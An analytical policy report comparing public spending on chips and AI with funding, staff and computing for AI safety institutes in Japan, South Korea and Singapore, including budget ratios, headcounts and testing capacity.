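|---|---|
| Research in four fields, in total | S$10.8bn |
| – Health | S$4.7bn |
| – Manufacturing, trade and connectivity | S$2.9bn |
| – Cities and sustainability | S$2.0bn |
| – Digital economy, including AI | S$1.2bn |
| Universities and research institutes | S$8.9bn |
| Innovation and enterprise | S$7.5bn |
| Talent | S$3.5bn |
| Reserve for new priorities and infrastructure | S$6.0bn |

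The digital economy has the smallest share of the four fields, and its S$1.2 billion has to cover AI, quantum technology, and digital trust and security. If that share funded the whole AI research plan, less than S$200 million would remain for the other two subjects over five years, which seems too little for a country with five national quantum programmes. The Straits Times reports that the plan also draws on the previous research budget, which would leave more for those subjects, although the council presents the full S$1 billion as a commitment under the current budget. Some of the money may also come from the universities' share, since public research institutions will host the new AI centres.

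The figure is larger if it includes AI projects funded under other headings. The council estimates that 7 per cent of the previous research budget went to projects explicitly linked to AI, including a medical model under health and AI tools for scientists under the universities' heading. That is about S$1.96 billion of the S$28 billion budget.

In February 2026 He Ting Ru, an opposition member of parliament, asked how the government would split the S$1 billion among fundamental research, applied research and talent. According to MDDI (2026), the ministry replied that "we generally do not disclose precise allocations", so that it could respond to new opportunities, and that experts and existing controls governed the spending. The ministry could publish what it has already spent and still keep its flexibility, which is a reasonable aim in a field that changes this fast. Without those figures,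 no legislator in Singapore can make the kind of count that Lee Ju-hee made in Seoul.

### Budget 2026

Wong, by then prime minister, presented the 2026 Budget on 12 February. His main AI announcement was a National AI Council, which he will chair. It will run "national AI missions" to put AI to use in advanced manufacturing, connectivity, finance and healthcare, according to Mothership's *S'pore to establish National AI Council, to be chaired by PM Wong* (2026). Wong argued that AI could help Singapore cope with its lack of natural resources, ageing population and shortage of workers, as Fortune (2026) reported.

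The missions have no fixed budget in the research plan, but the council promises there to add money "as needed". The 2026 Budget also widens tax incentives and grants to cover companies' AI costs, according to *Singapore to establish new National AI Council, chaired by Prime Minister Wong* (Tan and Tan, 2026). The cost of these measures depends on how many companies claim them, so it will be known only afterwards, if the government publishes it.

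Individual awards sometimes become public. The telecoms company Singtel won S$28 million from the government in June 2026 for its AI work (Young, 2026, *Singtel lands S$28 million funding from government for AI push*). That is more than half of the Digital Trust Centre's five-year grant.

### Chips: research money and private incentives

Singapore makes about a tenth of the world's chips and a fifth of its chipmaking equipment. Its factories specialise in flash memory and in chips for uses such as cars and 5G networks. They do not make the most advanced processors.

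In the 2024 Budget speech, Wong ruled out a "bidding war" with the major economies over chip subsidies. He cited Japan's ¥2 trillion for its chip industry, evidently the ¥1,986.7 billion in the fiscal 2023 supplementary budget. Instead, he offered a Refundable Investment Credit, which companies can earn by building or expanding a factory. An ordinary tax credit is worth nothing to a company that owes no tax, but the state pays out the unused part of a refundable credit in cash, so it works much like a grant.

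Wong put S$2 billion into the National Productivity Fund to pay for this credit and other incentives, and the 2025 Budget added S$3 billion, according to the Economic Development Board (EDB), the state agency that attracts foreign investment. The fund serves many industries, pays for worker training and does not include tax exemptions, so the S$5 billion does not measure chip support. EDB agrees incentives with companies one by one, and the terms for chipmakers are mostly unpublished.

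The published chip money is for research:

- The 2025 Budget gave S$500 million to a national research factory, where companies and scientists can test new chip designs and processes on industrial equipment. It should open in 2027 and concentrate first on advanced packaging, according to Petir's *Turbocharging local businesses and startups* (2025), from the ruling party's magazine.
- The research budget for 2026 to 2030 includes S$800 million for a programme that brings the state's chip research centres under one management.
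- Another S$60 million will create a centre for power electronics, according to EDB (2026).

Some totals for the research factory are double the correct figure because they include all of the S$1 billion the government announced for research infrastructure in 2025. EDB (2025) explains that this money also covers the renewal of the country's biomedical research district.

The S$800 million may overlap with the other two sums, since the programme will manage both the research factory and the power electronics centre. However, the council's research budget separately sets aside S$1 billion in its reserve for research infrastructure. If this is the same S$1 billion as in the 2025 Budget, which it may be, the factory's construction is on top of the S$800 million. Public chip research therefore comes to between S$800 million and S$1.36 billion. The plan has no heading for electronics as a whole,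 but the S$800 million is 28 per cent of the money for manufacturing, trade and connectivity.

Companies have put far more into the industry. Chipmakers committed more than S$30 billion in Singapore over four years, and Tan See Leng, the minister in charge of energy, science and technology, credited the state's past research spending with attracting them. Research centres probably helped, but two years earlier Wong had named other strengths: good connectivity, a reliable and stable business environment, and the number of leading chip companies already there. Neither minister estimated how much of the investment depended on tax incentives.

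### The Digital Trust Centre's S$50 million

The S$50 million comes from two public bodies, IMDA and the National Research Foundation. The grant began on 1 October 2022 and runs for five years, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute, so it should end in September 2027. IMDA's *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* places it under the research budget for 2021 to 2025, so the grant continues past that budget period.

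When the government announced the Digital Trust Centre in June 2022, AI was a minor part of its work. EDB said the centre would focus on trusted data sharing and computation, and on digital identity, and gave privacy protection as the example of a "trust technology". IMDA also mentioned trustworthy AI, meaning tools to check and explain how an AI system performs. The centre's first grants followed the same priorities. In a call that closed on 30 August 2023, it offered up to S$2 million per project, including overheads, for up to 36 months. The themes included ways to analyse data without exposing it, verification and authentication methods, and trusted computing.

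Projects from that call could run until late 2026 or beyond, so the centre had probably committed part of its money to privacy and identity research before it became the AI safety institute in May 2024. If it spent evenly, it would have used about S$16 million by then, leaving about S$34 million. The institute still lists its funding as the original S$50 million, which suggests the new role did not come with a large new grant.

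The centre does not publish how much of the money goes to AI safety. The possible range is wide:

| Share of the centre's money spent on AI safety | Yearly amount |
|---|---|
| All of it | S$10.0m |
| Half | S$5.0m |
| A fifth | S$2.0m |

The true share has almost certainly changed over time, because in 2024 the centre took on testing and international work that it had not planned in 2022. Some privacy research also helps make AI safer, for example by letting a tester examine sensitive data without identifying the people it describes. Calculating an exact split would require accounts for each project.

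### The AI Verify Foundation and newer safety research

In 2022, IMDA launched AI Verify, a toolkit that companies can use to test their AI systems against a set of governance principles. IMDA also set up the AI Verify Foundation to develop the toolkit. The foundation relies on its member companies and IMDA staff, so its costs are separate from the Digital Trust Centre's grant. A count of public spending on AI safety should include the salaries of those staff but not the companies' contributions.

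The salaries could matter because the centre's budget is small. Ten officials working on the toolkit, at an assumed cost of S$150,000 each, would add S$1.5 million a year, equal to 15 per cent of the centre's yearly grant. Company support also saves the state money, though member companies have an interest in tests that suit their own products.

Within a few years, universities could receive more safety money from the new AI research plan than the Digital Trust Centre does. One of the four subjects that the plan's new research centres will study is "responsible AI", which The Straits Times describes as the design of systems that resist malicious use, such as the production of harmful content. If the government divided the S$1 billion equally among the plan's three areas, and the money for fundamental research equally among the four subjects, responsible AI would get S$83 million, or about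 S$17 million a year. There is no reason to expect an equal division, however, and the ministry has declined to publish the real one.

The research plan also includes an AI security programme, which has no budget of its own. It covers attacks on AI systems, the use of AI to defend against attacks, and attackers' use of AI. Only the first is clearly about the safety of AI systems, so counting the whole programme as safety spending would raise the same problem as counting cybersecurity research in South Korea.

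The council plans a "common platform" for the Digital Trust Centre to develop and test technologies for safe and trustworthy AI, but again does not state a sum. The centre will need a new grant by October 2027. The money could come from the S$1.2 billion for the digital economy, if enough remains after the AI research plan, or from the S$5 billion that the council has reserved for new priorities. A grant for AI safety alone would be the first direct measure of AI safety spending in Singapore's budget.

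### Yearly amounts

| Programme | Total | Period | Yearly average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI strategy money from the 2024 Budget | More than S$1bn | Five years | S$200m |
| – of which computing | Up to S$500m | Probably the same | Up to S$100m |
| AI research plan | More than S$1bn | 2025–2030 | S$200m |
| Chip research programme | S$800m | Fiscal 2026–2030 | S$160m |
| National supercomputing | S$270m | Three years | S$90m |
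| Enterprise Compute Initiative | Up to S$150m | Unknown | Unknown |
| National chip research factory | S$500m | Opens in 2027 | Unknown |
| Incentives for chip factories | Unknown | Varies | Unknown |
| Digital Trust Centre | S$50m | October 2022–September 2027 | S$10m |

Fiscal 2026 is the best year to compare because the strategy money, the research plan, the chip research programme and the centre's grant all cover it. The first three add up to S$560 million, a ratio of 56 to 1 to the centre's grant. Adding the supercomputing grant and a third of the research factory's cost, assuming the government pays for it over three years, raises the total to about S$820 million and the ratio to 82 to 1. If only half of the centre's work is AI safety, the ratios double to 112 to 1 and 164 to 1.

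Yearly averages are rough because programmes usually spend less at first than later, and because several of these totals are minimums ("more than") or maximums ("up to"). Some money may also be counted in both the AI research plan and the strategy, since both include a scheme for visiting AI professors.

A comparison within the previous research budget avoids some of these problems, because both sums are research money from the same plan. The AI projects received about S$1.96 billion and the centre S$50 million, a ratio of about 39 to 1. Because the 7 per cent estimate is rounded, the ratio could be anywhere from 36 to 42 to 1. The S$50 million again includes privacy work, which this range does not adjust for.

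### Why the gap looks narrower

Part of the reason is a real difference in policy. Singapore has not announced a grant to match the ¥1.2 trillion that Japan offered TSMC for its two Kumamoto plants, and its spending on language models is tiny compared with South Korea's. A government that spends less on chip plants and language models will have a lower ratio even if it spends no more on safety than its neighbours.

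The rest comes from the way Singapore supports its chipmakers. Japan pays for factories with grants, which its budget papers list plant by plant, while Singapore offers tax credits and negotiated incentives whose cost per company is not public. If those incentives covered a tenth of the S$30 billion that chip companies committed over four years, they would cost S$3 billion, or S$750 million a year. Adding that to the S$560 million would raise the ratio from 56 to 1 to 131 to 1. If they covered a fifth, the ratio would be 206 to 1. Japan's law allows the state to pay up to half of the investment.

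These percentages are only illustrations, and the real one could be lower, because the government would not need to offer as much as Japan to a company that already has plants, suppliers and trained staff in Singapore. Even so, a modest incentive on investments of this size would exceed all the chip research funding the government has announced, so Singapore's ratio is better read as a minimum.

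## The three countries' figures on a common scale

In 2026 Japan put about 150 times as much public money into chips and AI as into AI safety, South Korea about 225 times and Singapore about 56 times. For these ratios, the period and type of funding match as closely as the published records allow. Other pairings of published figures give ratios from 14 to 1 to more than 200,000 to 1.

### Japan, step by step

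The ¥10 trillion framework is about 26,000 times the ¥380 million for J-AISI's first project. But the framework covers seven years of support, including shares and guarantees. The comparison therefore assumes that J-AISI would get nothing else until fiscal 2030, although the next supplementary budget already contained more money for the institute.

A newer total makes the ratio ten times larger. Yu (2026) reported in *Japan puts JPY101.6 trillion AI chip push at heart of JPY370 trillion* that the government's growth roadmap includes ¥101.6 trillion for AI and chips, about 267,000 times the ¥380 million. But the ¥370 trillion for all the key industries combines public and private investment over 14 years, according to The Star's *Ministry seeks unprecedented US$49bil budget* (2026), so companies would presumably supply much of the AI and chip money.

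Counting only one year of industrial support lowers the ratio sharply. The government planned ¥1,239 billion for chips and AI in fiscal 2026, about 3,300 times the ¥380 million for J-AISI's project. The two sums still cover different periods, because J-AISI's project ended just before fiscal 2026 began.

Replacing the ¥380 million with the ¥8.8 billion safety package gives a ratio of 141 to 1. Although the package comes from a fiscal 2025 budget, most of the spending probably falls in fiscal 2026. The industry figure of ¥1,239 billion still has problems, because it includes ¥150 billion for buying shares and leaves out the ¥252.5 billion that chips and AI received from the same supplementary budget as J-AISI.

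Adding the supplementary money and removing the shares gives ¥1,320.6 billion in grants and commissioned research on METI's list, a ratio of 150 to 1. Japanese officials combine the budgets in the same way. UDN's *日本政府明年度預算將創高 估達8,950億美元* quotes one who compared the ¥143 trillion that ministries requested for fiscal 2027 with ¥140.6 trillion, the sum of the fiscal 2025 supplementary and fiscal 2026 initial budgets. The requests were less than 2 per cent above that sum but 17 per cent above the initial budget alone.

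Some people would leave out chips altogether, since J-AISI tests AI rather than factories. Dividing the ¥387.3 billion for the domestic foundation model by ¥8.8 billion gives 44 to 1. However, that sum pays for one project, and it omits data centres and other ministries' AI programmes. The Cabinet Office's count of AI spending across the government is a better basis:

- The fiscal 2025 supplementary budget contained ¥438 billion for AI, including the safety package. Without the package, the ratio is 49 to 1.
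- Adding the fiscal 2026 initial budget brings AI spending to ¥940.7 billion and the ratio to 106 to 1.

The second ratio is more than twice the first because both budgets funded AI development, but the second budget had no identifiable line for J-AISI. The second ratio is the fairer comparison for a full year.

### Why loans and shares count for less than grants

A loan that the company repays costs the state only the discount on the interest. Economists measure this discount by the loan's grant equivalent, which is the sum lent minus the present value of the repayments, calculated at the interest rate a commercial lender would charge the same borrower.

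For a loan that the borrower repays in one sum at the end, with interest every year, the formula is:

G = L × (r − c) × [1 − (1 + r)^−T] ÷ r

Here L is the loan, r the commercial rate, c the state's rate and T the term in years. South Korea's enlarged chip package includes roughly 20 trillion won of loans. If companies borrowed the full amount for five years at 3 per cent instead of a commercial rate of 5 per cent, the grant equivalent would be 8.7 per cent of the loans, or about 1.7 trillion won. Over ten years it would be about 3.1 trillion won.

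The size of the subsidy in a low-interest loan depends on the borrower. For a risky start-up that would have to pay a bank 12 per cent, a five-year loan at 3 per cent includes a subsidy worth almost a third of the amount lent. If no bank would lend to the start-up at any interest rate, the loan may be little different from a grant.

The subsidy in a guarantee is the fee a private guarantor would charge for the same risk minus the fee the state charges. The subsidy in a share purchase is the price the state pays minus the price a private investor would have paid. If the state buys on the same terms as private investors, the subsidy is zero, even if the shares later lose value.

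That last test is hard to apply to Rapidus. The company doesn't yet mass-produce chips, so nobody can be sure what its shares are worth. The state completed a ¥150 billion investment in the company in June 2026, and METI is seeking the same amount for fiscal 2027, according to MLex's *Japan's METI seeks $940m for Rapidus in FY27 budget request* (2026). In a 2026 interview with a METI official, nippon.com's interviewer put the company's subsidies at more than ¥2 trillion, not counting the state's shares. A private investor might have paid much less for the shares without that support.

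The uncertainty has little effect on the yearly ratio. Treating all of the fiscal 2026 equity as a grant raises Japan's ratio from 150 to 167.

The ¥10 trillion framework includes ¥4 trillion of financial support. If the true subsidy in that support is between a tenth and a half, the framework is worth ¥6.4 trillion to ¥8 trillion in grants, or roughly ¥0.9 trillion to ¥1.1 trillion a year over seven years. Dividing the yearly amount by ¥8.8 billion gives a ratio of between 104 and 130 to 1, close to the result from the yearly budgets. Almost all of the apparent difference between the ratios of 26,000 to 1 and 150 to 1 comes from mismatched periods, a safety figure for a single small project, and financial support counted as grants.

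The state must borrow the money it lends and bears the loss if the company fails, so a loan's face value is the right figure for legislators who want to know how much risk the state has taken on. The grant equivalent is the right figure for comparing support for companies with safety testers' salaries, because salaries, unlike loans, aren't meant to be repaid.

### South Korea and Singapore

South Korea's 150 trillion won National Growth Fund is about 5,500 times MSIT's 27.4 billion won for AI safety and trust in 2027. But the fund runs for five years and makes recoverable investments, while MSIT's figure is one year of spending. Lee Ju-hee's ratio of 224 to 1 avoids both problems, and adding the industry ministry's money raises it to 360 to 1.

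The ratio may still leave out some chip money. The industry ministry was due to manage 2.1 trillion won of the new 2.6 trillion won chip account, according to 박 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 산업부 13.3조 '역대 최대'…반도체에 2.1조 투입*. If the ministry's AI and megaproject figure included none of that money, the ratio would be 436 to 1. The figure probably includes some of it, because it seems to cover the new chip cluster in the south-west.

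The National Growth Fund would change the result far more. If it invested 30 trillion won a year and all of it counted as grants, the 2027 ratio would rise from 360 to about 1,450. If a tenth of the money were a subsidy, the ratio would be about 470. Nobody has published the figures needed to work out the real share.

For 2026, the two ministries' industrial support is about 4,535 billion won and MSIT's safety funding is about 20.15 billion won, a ratio of 225 to 1. The ratio rises to about 267 to 1 after combining three quarters of South Korea's 2026 funding with a quarter of its 2027 funding, to cover the same twelve months as fiscal 2026 in Japan and Singapore. It rises this much because South Korea's industrial support more than doubles between the two years.

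The S$1 billion that Singapore's government promised over five years for its AI strategy is 20 times the Digital Trust Centre's five-year grant of S$50 million. Dividing it by the centre's yearly S$10 million would give a misleading ratio of 100 to 1. Adding the AI research plan raises the five-year ratio to 40 to 1, and adding chip research raises it to 56 to 1. Singapore's published figures include no large loans to convert. Its refundable credit for factories would count in full, but the cost for chipmakers is not public.

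### The figures side by side

The table uses exchange rates of ¥159.6, ₩1,325.7 and S$1.291 to the US dollar, the rates for 1 December 2026 listed in *Philippine peso, ringgit fall, Taiwan dollar rises among Asian currencies* (Sunny, 2026). It excludes loans and equity where they can be identified.

| | Japan | South Korea, 2026 | South Korea, 2027 | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly industrial support | ¥1,320.6bn ($8.3bn) | ₩4,535bn ($3.4bn) | ₩9,858bn ($7.4bn) | S$560m ($434m) |
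| Share of GDP | 0.20% | 0.17% | 0.37% | 0.08% |
| Yearly safety money | ¥8.8bn ($55m) | ₩20.15bn ($15m) | ₩27.4bn ($21m) | S$10m ($7.7m) |
| Share of GDP | 0.0013% | 0.0007% | 0.0010% | 0.0014% |
| Ratio | 150 to 1 | 225 to 1 | 360 to 1 | 56 to 1 |
| Period | Fiscal 2025 supplementary and fiscal 2026 initial budgets | Calendar year | Calendar year | Fiscal 2026, from multi-year averages |
| Kind of money | Grants and commissioned research | Budgets of two ministries; safety from one | Same as 2026; MSIT figures are proposals | Research and programme money; no tax incentives |
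| Confidence | Medium | Low to medium: partly worked out from growth rates | Medium | Low: no yearly accounts |

The GDP shares are based on GDPs of ¥670 trillion for Japan, ₩2,700 trillion for South Korea and S$740 billion for Singapore. The Singapore figure follows from the research council's statement that S$37 billion over five years is about 1 per cent of GDP. The other two are round estimates, and the chip boom may have made South Korea's GDP larger than the figure used here.

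The choice of exchange-rate date mostly affects South Korea. The dollar averaged 1,486 won in July 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Foreign Exchange Rates*, and the won had gained about 12 per cent by December. At July's rates South Korea's industrial support for 2027 is worth $6.6 billion rather than $7.4 billion. If the whole 2.1 trillion won of chip money is additional to that support, South Korea's total is higher than Japan's at December's rates ($9.0 billion against $8.3 billion) and slightly lower at July's ($8.0 billion against $8.1 billion). The ratios and GDP shares are the same at any exchange rate.

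### Which differences survive

Changing what counts as industry or safety changes the ratios as follows. Where South Korea has two figures, the first is for 2026 and the second for 2027; single figures are for 2027.

| What counts | Japan | South Korea | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 150 | 225 / 360 | 56 |
| AI without most chip support | 106 | 141 / 224 | 40 |
| Narrow safety count | 950 | 649 | 112 |
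| Broad safety count | 53 | 50 | 20 |
| Wider industrial support | 167 | 436 | 131 to 206 |

The narrow safety count includes only J-AISI's ¥1.39 billion project in Japan, MSIT's 15.2 billion won for AI safety technology in South Korea, and half of the Digital Trust Centre's grant in Singapore. The broad count uses Japan's ¥25.1 billion for AI governance in both budgets and adds all of MSIT's cybersecurity research. For Singapore, it adds S$17 million a year for "responsible AI", a guess based on an equal split of the research plan. The last row adds state shares in Japan, the chip account in South Korea, and tax incentives worth 10–20% of chipmakers' investment in Singapore.

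Industry receives far more funding than safety under every combination of counts. The ratios are lowest with the AI-only count for industry and the broad count for safety, at about 36 to 1 in Japan, 31 to 1 in South Korea and 14 to 1 in Singapore.

South Korea's industrial budget for 2027 is also the largest relative to GDP, at 0.37 per cent. Singapore's is 0.28 per cent, even with the higher guess for tax incentives. Japan may spend more in fiscal 2027 than in 2026. UDN puts METI's request for AI, chips and robots at about ¥2 trillion, which would be 0.30 per cent of GDP if the government granted all of it. South Korea's economy would have to be more than a fifth larger than assumed here for its share to fall to that level. In 2026, however, South Korea's share was slightly below Japan's.

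The ranking of Japan and South Korea depends on which programmes count as safety, and so does any claim that one government neglects safety more than the other. South Korea has the higher ratio in the main comparison, Japan has it under the narrow count of safety programmes, and the two are almost equal under the broad count.

Singapore's low ratio is more robust, but only for published funding. It is the lowest in the first four rows, though it could exceed Japan's if Singapore's tax incentives are generous. A fair comparison would also have to count tax support in the other two countries. South Korea's tax credits for chipmakers could add trillions of won. In December 2025, according to Japan's Cabinet Office, Takaichi promised a new tax break for investment and larger relief for research, and the Japanese figures above include neither.

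In the main comparison, safety spending is between 7 and 14 millionths of GDP in all three countries, while industrial support varies almost fivefold, so most of the difference in the ratios comes from industrial support. On the narrow count, Japan's safety spending drops to about 2 millionths of GDP, roughly a third of the level in the other two. The similarity in safety spending therefore depends on whether the robot research and the test-environment study in Japan's ¥8.8 billion package count as safety.

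## Staff numbers and computing power for testing

J-AISI had 31 people in April 2026, including staff who also held posts elsewhere. The South Korean government planned to expand its AISI to about 30 people, and six people there were testing AI models in September 2026. In Singapore, a university centre and a government agency share the institute's work, so the best available figure is a rough upper limit of 67 people, based on what the centre's grant could pay for. The Korean institute tests models on five servers, while the state has bought more than 13,000 processors for developers.

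### What each headcount includes

A total headcount covers everyone at an institute, including managers, lawyers and people who work there one day a week. A full-time equivalent figure adds up working time, so two half-time employees count as one. A count of evaluators covers only the people who test AI models, who can be a small fraction of the staff.

The Japanese figure of 31, from Japan's Cabinet Office, is a total headcount. Kenji Hiramoto, J-AISI's deputy director, said in February 2026 that about 20 people worked there full-time and about 10 also had another job (Mynavi News, *日本のAIセーフティをリードするAISI*). The full-time equivalent was about 25 if those 10 spent half their time at J-AISI, or about 22 if they spent one day a week there.

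Only some of these people are evaluators, because J-AISI's six teams also write guidelines, work on international standards and make teaching materials. The Cabinet Office concluded in April that J-AISI did not have enough staff or money to build evaluation tools or test models itself. J-AISI might therefore have had almost no full-time model testers.

The Korean figure of 30 is a planned staff number. In October 2024 the government planned to open the institute with 10 people from ETRI and a few on loan from other bodies, then add about 20 more from 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*. The institute opened with eight people from ETRI and planned to have 18 by January 2025, Asia Business Daily reported from the opening ceremony.

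The figure of six evaluators comes from Lee Jeong-heon, a Democratic Party legislator who obtained data from MSIT and the institute. According to 김 (2026), in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*, the institute's evaluation office had seven people, one of whom dealt with law and standards of conduct. The other six test whether models would help with a cyberattack or give out dangerous biological information, and whether users can get around the safeguards. The count leaves out the rest of the institute, which the government designed with separate divisions for policy and technology. If the institute has reached 30 people, a fifth of them are evaluators.

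Headlines compared South Korea's six staff, only part of its planned total, with much larger figures for other countries that were mostly totals. Official comparisons put the British institute at about 200 people and the American one at about 30. South Korea's planned total would match the American and Japanese institutes but fall far short of the British one.

Staff counts for the same institute can differ by a factor of two. The Cabinet Office lists 200 staff at the British institute, about 90 of them specialists, and 김 reports more than 100 technical staff. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Indian Express, gives a total of "roughly 100 employees", which is probably the number of technical staff alone.

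Lee Jeong-heon's data also includes the Korean AISI's 2026 budget, which MSIT does not list separately in its own. It is 8.9 billion won (about $6.7 million), about 44 per cent of the ministry's safety and trust money for the year. Six evaluators at an assumed cost of 150 million won each would take up only a tenth of it. The rest must pay for other staff, computing and contracts, but a small budget does not fully explain why the institute has so few evaluators.

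Singapore's staff are harder to count because the Digital Trust Centre does the institute's work "in partnership with" IMDA, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute. A count of the centre's employees would leave out IMDA's officials but include researchers who work on privacy and digital identity. Some of the centre's people also have several jobs. Lam Kwok Yan, the executive director, is also a professor and an associate vice president of the university and runs a research centre on privacy, according to the Digital Trust Centre's *Our People*.

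The centre could employ at most 67 people if it spent its whole grant of S$10 million a year on staff who cost S$150,000 each. The true number is probably much lower, because the grant also funds research projects elsewhere. The centre aims to train 100 researchers, but most of them will presumably work for other employers.

### Japan's targets of 60, 100 and 200

Japan has published three staffing targets for J-AISI, and only two of them have dates.

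| Target | Who set it | Deadline | People needed beyond the 31 of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | The ruling party's proposal, December 2025; Cabinet Office roadmap, April 2026 | Fiscal 2026, which ends in March 2027 | 29 |
| 100 | Cabinet Office roadmap | Fiscal 2028, which ends in March 2029 | 69 |
| 200 | Prime Minister Takaichi, December 2025 | None | 169 |

A draft of the government's AI plan set the first target in early December 2025, calling for J-AISI to double its staff of roughly 30 "immediately", according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025). On 19 December a committee of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party proposed a staff of 60, with the British institute as the model. The same day Takaichi told her ministers to bring together people from industry, universities and every ministry and aim for a staff of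 200, on a par with Britain's.

The roadmap from Japan's Cabinet Office implies that J-AISI will add 20 people a year between fiscal 2026 and fiscal 2028. If it continued at that rate, it would reach 200 around March 2034. The British institute may grow beyond 200, since Japan's Cabinet Office lists its target as 300.

Hiring started slowly. J-AISI published a recruitment and secondment guide a week after Takaichi's instruction, but it had about 30 staff in both December and February, and 31 in April. The Cabinet Office began asking ministries to lend officials in mid-February and was still arranging the 13 secondments on 7 April. If all 13 officials arrive and nobody leaves, J-AISI will need to hire another 16 people by March 2027 to reach 60. Lee Jeong-heon's data list 31 staff for Japan in September, but that figure may repeat the April count, so it is weak evidence about the summer's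 recruitment.

The secondments will increase J-AISI's staff faster than its ability to test models. Besides the three administrators, the Cabinet Office wanted five officials to write safety guidelines for fields such as health care and finance and to work on data quality and certification. Three more would handle AI security and national security, one would deal with foreign institutes, and one would survey how people use AI. Only the security posts look likely to involve much testing. Direct hiring matters more for testing, because J-AISI was looking mainly for researchers and engineers.

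### Pay and recruitment

The safety institutes compete for staff with companies that pay AI specialists more than most public bodies can. When the Korean AISI opened in 2024, Asia Business Daily wrote that the British institute's salaries, reportedly up to 200 million won (about $150,000), gave it an advantage in hiring. In December 2025, Japan's ruling party proposed that the government let J-AISI hire experts on flexible annual salaries above civil service rates. In April, the Cabinet Office was still working out how to carry out the party's proposals.

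The clearest recent evidence on pay comes from another part of the South Korean government. In July 2026 MSIT set up a unit to build public AI services with specialists it would hire from industry. It advertised 26 posts and selected 11 people, but four withdrew, so it expected to hire seven, according to 아이뉴스24's *"개발자도 안 뽑히고 사업도 중복"* (2026). The normal salary ceiling was below 100 million won for 23 of the 26 posts. AI developers with more than 12 years' experience earned 106.6 million won on average in early 2025, and some at large companies made about 200 million with bonuses.

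The pay ceiling is therefore slightly below the average for experienced developers and about half of what the best paid earn. This makes pay a plausible reason for the shortfall, especially for the four people who turned down a job after being selected. Other possible reasons are that the unit was new, its posts were for fixed terms, and it may have rejected some applicants for lack of skill. The ministry budgeted 686 million won for the unit's salaries in 2026 and 2027 together, or about 26 million won for each of the 26 posts over the two years. Either the ministry expected few people to start soon or it planned to pay some of them from another budget.

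The Korean AISI's staff work for a state research institute rather than the civil service, so different rules apply. But it recruits from the same pool of people as the unit and could also have trouble filling posts. The opposition People Power Party used the unit's unfilled posts as one argument for cutting its entire 2027 running budget of 6.8 billion won. A safety institute that received money for posts and failed to fill them could face the same demand.

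Higher pay would not help much if there were too few trained people. Park Ji-hwan, head of the company Think for BL, told 김 that South Korea has training programmes for AI, chips and security but none with a full curriculum for people who check whether AI is reliable. His company sells such training, so he has an interest in the claim, but J-AISI also reports a shortage of AI specialists.

### What a headcount leaves out

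J-AISI's headcount excludes researchers at partner institutes such as NII, as well as contractors, who do some of its most technical work. For example, NEC and other companies built the tool J-AISI published to check automatically whether an AI system produces harmful output. A government could therefore increase testing capacity without adding staff to the institute, and adding 30 people to write guidance would not increase it.

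A larger staff also does not guarantee access to the most important models. In April 2026 the British institute was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test its Mythos model, according to The Indian Express. Staff may still affect access, because a developer has more reason to share a model with people who can find its faults. The British testers got past the safeguards on a new version of ChatGPT in about six hours and reported their findings to OpenAI.

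Headcount also doesn't show turnover. An institute with 30 people that replaces half of them every year will spend much of its time training new staff. This is a particular risk for J-AISI because some of its staff are seconded officials.

### Computing for tests

The Korean AISI uses five servers with graphics processors (GPUs), two of which it rents from a private cloud company, according to 김. If each server holds eight GPUs, like those in the state's support programme, the institute uses about 40.

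| Computing in South Korea | GPUs | Compared with the institute's 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest allotment for one project in the state programme | 16 | 0.4 times |
| Largest allotment for one project | 256 | 6 times |
| Each company in the state's foundation model project, July 2026 | 735 | 18 times |
| Processors that the state bought with its 2025 supplementary budget | 13,136 | 328 times |
| Further purchase planned for 2026 | 15,000 | 375 times |

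ZDNet Korea's *李 'AI 고속도로'가 바꾼 판…정부 GPU 지원, 스타트업 실험에 불 붙였다* gives the sizes of the state programme and its allotments, and Kyunghyang Shinmun's *배경훈 부총리 "AI 추가 투자 위해 정부 내부서 설득 중"* (2026) gives the figure for the foundation model project. The three cloud companies' clusters that ZDNet Korea describes total 10,456 GPUs, so developers may not be able to use all 13,136. Even 10,456 is about 260 times the institute's number. Bae, the science minister, said in July that companies would need 10,000 GPUs each to build a model at the level of Mythos.

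Testing should need far less computing power than development, because a tester runs a finished model while a developer has to train it. But the model must still fit in the processors' memory. At the usual two bytes for each parameter (the numbers a model learns in training), a model with a trillion parameters takes up 2,000 gigabytes. A server with eight Nvidia H200 processors has about 1,130 gigabytes, so a tester needs two servers to run one copy. Compressing the model would save memory but might slightly change the behaviour being tested.

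Lee Jeong-heon's office similarly concluded that the institute could not adequately test models of this size or models without safeguards. The shortage matters less when testers can use a model on the developer's servers. It matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and for attacks that require thousands of automated attempts.

J-AISI had no dedicated test environment in April 2026. The Cabinet Office wants to build one with IPA, NICT and other partners to test the latest models for dangerous uses, but the ¥8.8 billion package covers only preparatory studies. Meanwhile, METI is subsidising data centres to increase the computing capacity available to developers eightfold by March 2028. Singapore's Digital Trust Centre belongs to a university and may be able to share machines with other research projects, so a list of its own servers would not show how much testing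 it can do.

One solution is to give the institutes a share of the computing power that the state already buys. Britain gives its institute priority access to a £1.5 billion national computing programme, according to Lee Jeong-heon's data. In South Korea, universities and research institutes can use the state's GPUs free of charge, so the Korean AISI might be eligible as part of ETRI. The largest allotment has more than six times as many GPUs as the institute uses now.

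The state may also have spare computing capacity. 남 and 한 (2026) report in *정부 지원 GPU 70%, 가동률 50% 미만…AI 자원 관리 공백* that 70 per cent of the GPUs allotted through the government's high-performance computing programme ran at less than half capacity. The programme provided 1,000 GPUs in late 2025. If it was still that size, the unused capacity equalled at least 350 GPUs, almost nine times as many as the Korean AISI has. Safety testers could not have used all of it, because projects may need their GPUs at unpredictable times, but a scheduling system could let testers use them overnight or between training runs.

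## Laws and organisation charts: which ministries host the institutes

In all three countries, public bodies that pay for AI development also oversee or fund the AI safety institute. J-AISI's secretariat is part of IPA, an agency under METI and the Digital Agency. The Korean AISI is part of ETRI, a research institute under MSIT. Singapore's Digital Trust Centre belongs to a university, but IMDA, which promotes the digital industry, is one of its two funders. None of the three institutes can order a company to hand over or change a model.

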